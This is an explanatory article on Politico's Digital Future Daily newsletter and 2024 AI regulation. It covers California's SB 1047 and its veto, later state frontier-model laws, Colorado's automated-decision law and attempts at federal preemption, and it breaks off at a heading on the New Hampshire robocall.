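# Politico's Digital Future Daily and the AI Rules of 2024: SB 1047, State Bills, the EU AI Act and Election Deepfakes

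## The newsletter and the rules it followed in 2024

In 2024 Digital Future Daily was the weekday newsletter on emerging technology and policy at Politico, an American political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. That year legislators in the United States and Europe were trying to write the first broad rules for artificial intelligence (AI). California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union enacted its AI Act. Several American states passed laws on automated decisions or on deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, was responsible for testing advanced models and writing guidance but had no power to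 regulate.

This account describes the newsletter's coverage using only trade-press notices, a conference page and the listings of a nonprofit that tracks technology news. It does not draw on the newsletter's own issues.

### Who made it, and for whom

Steve Heuser created the newsletter while he was editor of Politico Magazine. Talking Biz News' *Politico names Heuser its global tech editor* reproduces a staff memo in which Sudeep Reddy, Politico's global managing editor, called Heuser the newsletter's "architect" and said it launched "this spring". The memo doesn't give a year, but it announces Heuser's promotion to global technology editor, which *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* (Roush, 2026) dates to 2022. So the newsletter began in spring 2022, some months before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject in Washington.

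Reddy described the subject of Digital Future Daily as "the next wave of technology" and its purpose as widening Politico's coverage of power and emerging industries. Politico already covered daily technology policy in another newsletter, Morning Tech, which a January 2023 memo on Talking Biz News praises for its reporting on Congress and its "influential inboxes". The same memo mentions special editions of Digital Future Daily from CES, the annual consumer technology show in Las Vegas. This suggests that Morning Tech was for readers who needed daily news from Congress and Digital Future Daily was for those with a longer view, though neither memo defines the audience or gives subscriber numbers.

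Derek Robertson was one of the newsletter's writers in 2024. SXSW's speaker page *Derek Robertson*, for a session at the Texas festival on March 10, 2024, lists him as a contributor to Politico Magazine and a reporter for the newsletter who covers "the intersection of emerging technology, politics, and Silicon Valley culture".

The record of the newsletter's later history is patchy. Heuser left Politico in March 2026 in a restructuring. Days later, Roush (2026), in *Vox hires Heuser as executive editor*, called Digital Future Daily "now the site's most popular policy newsletter". The notice was about Heuser's new job and gave no readership figures, so it is better evidence that the newsletter was still running than that it was the most popular. By December 2026 Politico had a technology newsletter called "Decoded by Politico", according to Roush (2026), in *Politico is launching a tech legal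 newsletter*. Roush does not say whether Decoded replaced Digital Future Daily or ran alongside it.

### What Politico's technology writers covered

The best independent evidence of the 2024 coverage is at the Benton Institute, an American nonprofit that works on broadband policy and publishes a daily digest of communications and technology news. Its listings give headlines and sometimes an opening paragraph. They credit "Politico" or an individual writer and do not name the newsletter, so they show what Politico's technology writers were working on but not exactly where each piece appeared.

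Benton Institute's *Politico* feed carried "The limits of state AI legislation" as early as April 30, 2024, in the same fortnight as articles on TikTok in Europe and on net neutrality. Benton Institute's *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), with the AI Safety Institute's director, followed on July 26. "5 questions" was a recurring format. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had answered a set in April, and Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union answered one for Robertson. Leventoff's questions covered an underrated big idea, an overhyped technology and a book that had shaped her view of the future. She named AI as the overhyped technology but added that it was also "a little bit under-hyped".

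Robertson's own pieces, collected on the Benton Institute's *Derek Robertson* page, lean towards the politics of AI, and two are about opinion polls. "Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk" covers the plan for AI legislation that a bipartisan group of senators published in May 2024. It opens by describing Washington as "fumbling" through bills on global competition, deepfakes and the government's own use of AI. "Poll: AI is looking more partisan" notes that frontier technology had so far divided the parties less than most subjects, and warns that this might be changing. The page gives no dates, but it seems to list the newest pieces first, which would place the partisanship poll somewhere between the leadership crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 and Elon Musk's quarrel with a Brazilian judge in April 2024.

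Much of the rest of the coverage was about the presidential campaign. In "It's Trump's 'technopoly' now" Robertson reported that Donald Trump had called AI "a superpower" and also "very disconcerting", and had spoken of $12 million in donations from unnamed Bay Area "super-geniuses". Robertson read the donations as a sign that Trump now led the right-leaning, crypto-friendly wing of Silicon Valley. A piece on JD Vance, Trump's running mate, began with his past as a venture capitalist, and its headline tied him to the investor Peter Thiel. When Kamala Harris became the likely Democratic candidate, Robertson presented the election as a choice between two visions of the future, both shaped by California. Another piece covered a survey of nearly 1,000 people on what voters wanted from Trump on AI. The results might trouble both open-source enthusiasts and people who want AI development to go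 as fast as possible.

This selection is limited evidence of what the newsletter covered, because Benton's editors chose what suited their own readers and some of Robertson's pieces may have run in the magazine. Tech Policy Press' *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024) records that Politico drew attention to a policy brief from Data & Society, a research institute, on bringing social-science expertise into AI governance. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Politico reported in August on a deal in the making between California, Google and news publishers that would pay for journalism and an "AI Innovation Accelerator". Both sources credit Politico without naming a particular newsletter.

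### The ideas behind the rules

A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators turned to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, an article from a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes a 2025 California bill that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and SB 1047 used it too. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

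A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days, and they would pass the European threshold in under 12 days. The thresholds count operations over the whole training run. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the unit as operations "per second", but that would measure the speed of the hardware, not the amount of computation used in training.

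Compute is a practical measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and know in advance whether the law applies. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses, and a smaller model may turn out to be dangerous while a very large one may be harmless. To address this, American bills often add a threshold for training cost or company revenue, according to CSIS, while the EU can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk.

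The rules of 2024 also differed in whether they were binding. A binding rule is a law backed by a penalty or a right to sue, while a company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments on sexual deepfakes, organised by the White House. They promised to source their training data responsibly, test their systems against abusive output and remove nude images from AI training datasets (Axios, 2024). A binding measure, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. It had passed the Senate in July and was waiting in the House. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Axios that the company promises still left room for Congress to act, and pointed to that bill.

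At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary rules specific to frontier models. CSIS ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. It explains that companies negotiated the text in the weeks before the summit and wanted to make safety decisions themselves, but adds that they did not necessarily want to do less.

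Most state AI laws regulated uses of the technology. A ban on deceptive election deepfakes applies to the person who makes or spreads one, whatever software they used, and a law on automated lending decisions applies largely to the lender. By August 2024, thirty-one states had passed some kind of AI law, according to a Cato Institute count cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, and nearly all of these laws were of this type. SB 1047 instead regulated the model, placing duties on its developer that began before any customer had used the product. Much of the year's argument was about whether the burden should fall on developers or on deployers, the customers who put a model to use. A law on uses can draw on existing ideas about fraud or discrimination, but it may apply too late if the harm is very large. Regulating the model allows earlier action but makes the developer answer for what strangers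 might do with it.

### The year in dates

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21 | A robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice reaches voters in New Hampshire, two days before the state's primary |
| February | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| March 13 | The European Parliament approves the AI Act |
| May | Colorado enacts a law on high-risk systems, meaning AI systems whose use, such as in hiring or lending, brings extra legal duties; US senators publish their AI road map; companies sign the Seoul commitments |
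| June | The EU enacts the AI Act, which enters into force on August 1 |
| July | The US Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act |
| August | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| September | Six organisations sign the White House commitments on sexual imagery; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 on September 29 |
| November 5 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election |

Federal activity beyond the DEFIANCE Act included several AI bills that the Senate Commerce Committee advanced in July (Tech Policy Press, *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2024), but Congress passed no general AI law that year. By late summer attention had shifted to Sacramento, where several AI bills were moving at once, according to Tech Policy Press' *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024). Newsom vetoed SB 1047 thirty-seven days before the election.

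### How the press framed the California bill

In August 2024, with SB 1047 close to its final votes, the Columbia Journalism Review surveyed what journalists and their sources thought of the bill. The magazine took its central question from Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer: if an AI causes harm, should the blame fall on the AI or on the person who used it? The question slightly misstates the bill, which placed duties on the company that built an AI, not on the AI itself. The law also doesn't usually have to choose, since it can punish the person who misuses a product and still require care from the manufacturer.

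Kelsey Piper of Vox framed the problem in terms of legal liability. Carmakers are liable when a faulty car hurts someone, but search engine makers are not liable in the same way when someone looks up how to do harm. An AI assistant resembles both. It retrieves information like a search engine, but it also composes plans and writes working code, and its developer decides how it behaves when a user asks for something dangerous. SB 1047 seems more natural to people who think an AI assistant is closer to a car.

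Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which cuts onions and can also stab people. Nobody puts an off-switch on a knife, he argued, so governments should go after the misuse. The comparison holds if a model adds little to what a malicious person could already do, but not if it lets someone with no training build a weapon they could never have built alone. Whether models could do that was the factual point in dispute. Jeremy Nixon, the head of an AI startup, thought that probably every model had hazardous capabilities as the bill defined them, so it made no sense to single out the largest.

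Other critics treated the danger as fiction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the bill's premise a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario", and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The press used the term "kill switch" for the requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down. This language shifts the argument from what developers should have to do to whether machines will rebel. But several of the harms the bill listed could come from a person using a model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, without any machine rebelling.

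The survey quoted mostly critics of the bill, with direct quotations from nine critics or groups of critics and only one supporter, Wiener. It mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known scientist who supported the bill, but did not quote him. This may reflect who was most vocal that month more than any preference of the magazine's. The survey also included the law professor Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to be liable even for harm they could not have foreseen.

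*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, set the bill in a wider debate about innovation and safety, and about what part, if any, states should play in regulating AI. The role of states hardly comes up in the talk of knives and cars, though it was the subject of Politico's April piece on the limits of state legislation. In its analysis of the bill, a California Assembly committee complained that it had produced "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception", but said its requirements were not onerous, partly because they would apply only to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train.

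## California's SB 1047: duties, opponents and veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Supporters and opponents argued over the bill for the next seven months as its text kept changing, and some of the best-known complaints concern clauses removed before the final votes. This section therefore starts with the version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

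### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered one, which means training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

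A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text:

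6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

That is just over the compute threshold, and training on 16 trillion tokens would put the model just under it. The bill also has a cost threshold of $100 million. On chips that sustain 10^15 operations a second, the run takes about 28 million chip-hours, so it reaches that threshold only if a chip-hour costs about $3.50 or more. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $57 million and the bill does not apply.

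### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harms, when it would shut the model down and how it would account for changes that others might later make to the model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

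Before releasing a model, the bill also required the developer to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The company made that judgment without needing an official's approval, but the attorney general could challenge it afterwards.

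The bill defined *critical harm* to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which partly answers the complaint that models only repeat publicly available information.

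The bill required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation if they took concerns to the state, including concerns about dangerous models below the size threshold and cases where the company had broken no law. Firms that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

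Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main enforcement clause. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster, though the court could add damages. The attorney general had to show a violation, and a developer that had taken reasonable care had a defence even if a critical harm occurred.

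### What the amendments removed

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long letter criticizing the bill on August 2, two weeks before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee amended it. Comparing those criticisms with the final text gives a fair picture of what changed.

| The bill as Andreessen Horowitz described it on August 2 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Developers certify risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement, with no mention of perjury |
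| Safety protocols must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers must take "reasonable care" |
| A new Frontier Model Division can change the thresholds | An existing state agency changes them, with approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Fine-tuned models are covered whatever the cost | Fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million |
| The shutdown duty reaches models outside the developer's control | It reaches only models the developer controls |
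| Competitors could obtain safety documents through public records requests | Protocols and audit reports are exempt from such requests |

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, so courts have long experience applying it. Removing the perjury provision mattered most to company founders, because warnings about criminal liability had been based on it.

Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had asked for many of the changes. On August 21 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between its own proposal and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill. It said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

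### The supporters' case

Wiener argued that the bill only made it a legal duty for the largest companies to do what they had already promised the White House, and later the Seoul summit, they would do, which was test their models for dangerous capabilities. He saw no reason for the public to rely on unenforceable commitments. In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, he also pointed out that the bill was milder than the licensing system OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate.

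Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, made the scientific argument for the bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the launch release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Hinton recalled that nobody working on the early algorithms forty years before, himself included, had foreseen how far AI would go, and he wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio said that systems beyond a certain level of capability can endanger the public and so need proper testing. In the release, neither explained why that level should be 10^26 operations. According to the release, a system of that size would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence, so the sponsors chose the number before anyone could have tested such a model.

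The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, that California was home to most of the top AI laboratories, so a state law would reach much of the industry.

### The objections and the replies

Andreessen Horowitz worried mainly about startups. It argued that young AI companies often raise more than $100 million, that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and that paperwork a large company hands to its lawyers would cripple a small one. Wiener replied that the cost threshold excluded the vast majority of developers. His argument was stronger on the 2024 text, because raising $100 million is not the same as spending it on one training run. The firm also counted three existing models above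 3 × 10^25 operations, but it counted models trained from scratch, and the bill used that figure for fine-tuning. The firm's concern about growth is stronger, although the cost threshold would have excluded many cheaper models even as the compute threshold became easier to reach.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, were a harder case. Andreessen Horowitz valued them for letting outsiders inspect the technology and for lowering the cost of entry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that August that the bill would hurt open-source work and academic research. Wiener answered that developers had no duty to shut down a model that had left their possession, and the final text confirms this. But they still had to take reasonable care over modified copies, including those whose safeguards a stranger had removed. A company that offers its model only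 through its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, whereas one that publishes the weights has to make the right decision before release. The duty therefore weighed more heavily on open developers, though supporters could fairly call that the correct incentive if a model can help build a weapon.

The startup incubator Y Combinator said in a letter that June that responsibility for misuse should fall on the people who misuse a model. Sebastian Thrun made the same point with his kitchen-knife comparison. Andreessen Horowitz added that making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Relying on criminal law works best for harms that police can deter, and someone ready to release a pathogen may not be easy to deter.

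Lofgren thought the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener said that existential risk was not its focus. He pointed to risks such as engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both listed weapons risks for their own models. He also cited the impression, though not a measurement, of an expert who had tested one model and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. His reply to the charge of neglect was stronger, because Sacramento considers bills one at a time and the legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, including several on deepfakes.

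Lofgren also argued that the safety standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener pointed to draft federal guidance and the Seoul commitments. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024), whose senior member was Lofgren, acknowledged the improvements in a letter but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

People who agreed on much else disagreed about whether a state should act at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. Wiener replied that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of the floppy disk, while California had acted on privacy and net neutrality. Andreessen Horowitz also raised a constitutional objection. Courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states out of proportion to the local benefit,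 and the firm argued that the bill was not limited to companies with a link to California. Wiener said it applied only to companies doing business there. The final text has no such clause, so the firm's reading was more accurate, though a court might have imposed the limit itself.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. FastDemocracy's roll-call listing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows 48 Assembly members in favour, perhaps because a member changed sides after the vote. Either count is a large majority but short of the 54 Assembly votes needed to override a veto.

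Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 because he objected to its design. In his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*), he rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

He objected first to the size threshold, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". There is now good evidence for part of this prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform*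 (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, suggests that Anthropic's very strongest models may be among the exceptions. Even so, the bill's original threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed many of the models Anthropic released that year.

The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. But the original thresholds would have applied throughout 2026, and the agency could not change the $100 million cost floor, which was adjustable only for inflation. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, at $3.50 a chip-hour on the chips in the earlier example, costs about $50 million, so it would have stayed outside the law however far the agency lowered the compute threshold. Newsom had therefore found a real defect that the bill only partly fixed, but his veto left the smaller models uncovered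 too.

Newsom's next objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This objection is weaker, because the duties fell on the developer and concerned critical harms. A business that used a covered model to answer customer emails took on none of them. Deployment matters a great deal for AI in hiring or lending but less for weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen can do so from an ordinary chat window.

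Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute. The bill already told developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's auditing rules to be consistent with it. However, nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26 operations. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and then following it.

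### The laws that followed

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that several academics would lead an analysis of the risks of leading models. They included Fei-Fei Li, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). In July 2025 Wiener added a narrower plan to an existing bill, SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the plan as a set of transparency requirements with stronger protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed the bill that September. SB 53 keeps the published safety framework and the incident reports but drops the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also uses the 10^26 threshold, which Newsom had criticised.

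SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 53 also defines catastrophe more exactly than SB 1047, which used the phrase "mass casualties". The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives SB 53's definition as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

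New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred some risky releases and required companies to report safety incidents to the public. The final law closely follows California's model, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised it for adding to a common standard rather than to a patchwork of state rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers of models above 10^26 operations will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. The incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Registration opened on November 10, 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general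 announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois restored a requirement that California had given up, independent audits of developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that legislators had modelled it on the California and New York bills. The Illinois law adds the audits, which are annual, and Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, treated them as its central feature. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

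*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this emphasis on disclosure by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that companies largely write the commitments the state holds them to. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier models.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also wants the threshold lowered. It had called 10^26 operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU uses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), said the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

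## State laws on automated decisions and election deepfakes

SB 1047 drew most of the attention in 2024, but state legislatures passed many other technology laws that year. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), an annual survey from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, counts 238 across all 46 states that held a legislative session. More than 100 dealt with AI. The rest covered subjects such as privacy, children's safety online, cryptocurrency and tax breaks for data centres. The survey reports a 163% increase from 2023, counting only the six subjects that appeared in both years' reports.

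A short ban on sexual deepfakes adds as much to the count as a 26-page statute on automated decisions. Most of the AI laws were narrow, on sexual imagery, political deepfakes or copyright. CSMaP also links the surge to one-party government, because 89% of the laws came from the 40 states where one party held the governorship and both chambers. But those were 80% of all states, so one-party control probably explains less than the 89% figure suggests.

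Colorado was the only state to pass a comprehensive AI law in 2024. Efforts in California and Connecticut failed.

### How Colorado's law was meant to work

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on May 17, 2024, about five weeks after its introduction, and its main requirements were due to take effect on February 1, 2026. As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any AI system that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a "substantial factor" in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law called these systems high-risk, a term the EU AI Act also uses.

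The law targeted *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" extended the law to systems that put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. For instance, software that marks down applicants for gaps in employment may reject more mothers than fathers.

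If a company with 300 employees bought software to rank job applicants, for example, the software's developer had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also had to give the employer documentation on the training data, the system's known limits and its bias testing. If the developer learned that the software had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its other customers.

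The employer also had to take reasonable care. It had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact every year and tell applicants about the AI before using it to help decide their cases. It had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, an account of the AI's part in it, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Employers with fewer than 50 staff still had to notify applicants, but they could skip the programme and the assessment if they used the software as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment.

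Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A rejected applicant could not sue under it but kept any existing right to sue for discrimination. A company that followed the prescribed steps was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to rebut that presumption. This gave companies a clear way to comply, but it also made an employer that had documented those steps hard to penalise even if its software discriminated.

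Connecticut nearly passed a similar law first. State senator James Maroney's bill, which would have put comparable duties on developers and deployers, passed the Senate in April 2024. Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he did not want his state to regulate a young industry on its own, and the session ended in May without a House vote. Polis had much the same worry but signed Colorado's bill and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Connecticut eventually passed a broad AI law, which began to apply on October 1, 2026, and requires employers, among other things, to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

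### Narrow definitions and differing rules

Consumer advocates complained that such laws define their scope too narrowly and let companies decide whether they fall inside it. Colorado's law defined "substantial factor" fairly broadly, including any AI recommendation used as a basis for a decision. But it exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" without defining the phrase. An employer might decide that sorting applications was such a task and not notify applicants, who would then have no reason to suspect that software had ranked them.

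New York City's experience suggests the worry is realistic. Since 2023 a city law has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its software out of scope has nothing to publish.

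Unions also had doubts about Colorado's bill. The Colorado General Assembly's hearing record (2024) lists Kjersten Forseth, representing the state's AFL-CIO union federation, among the witnesses against it.

Businesses objected that each state was writing different rules. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still objecting, arguing in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the draft rules for Colorado's replacement law went beyond the statute and differed needlessly from federal and other state frameworks. Colorado's 2024 law would have accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar. This would have saved a national company some duplicated work, but the company would still have had to check whether each state's definitions covered its software.

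The two complaints conflict because a broad definition covers more of the decisions that consumer advocates care about but also brings in more companies that must then compare the rules of several states.

### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer.

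Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law still covers consequential decisions but applies to "automated decision-making technology", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines as technology that processes personal data and computes outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores. Scace explains that the old law required steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one is mainly about notice. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called it a "lighter-touch" regime that drops several duties for developers and deployers.

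Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions, but the two have very different thresholds, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). In October, Colorado was still drafting the detailed rules. The attorney general's office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise did not bind later decisions and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

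### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law can displace, or *preempt*, state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers tried again that November. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

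An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, has opposed every federal move since that order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law, though only if Congress has given it that power.

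Congress could override state AI laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three-year override is much more limited than the ban of 2025, and its Democratic co-author makes it harder to dismiss as a partisan attack on the states. But by late November no general override had become law, and companies were preparing for the January deadlines.

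### The New Hampshire robocall

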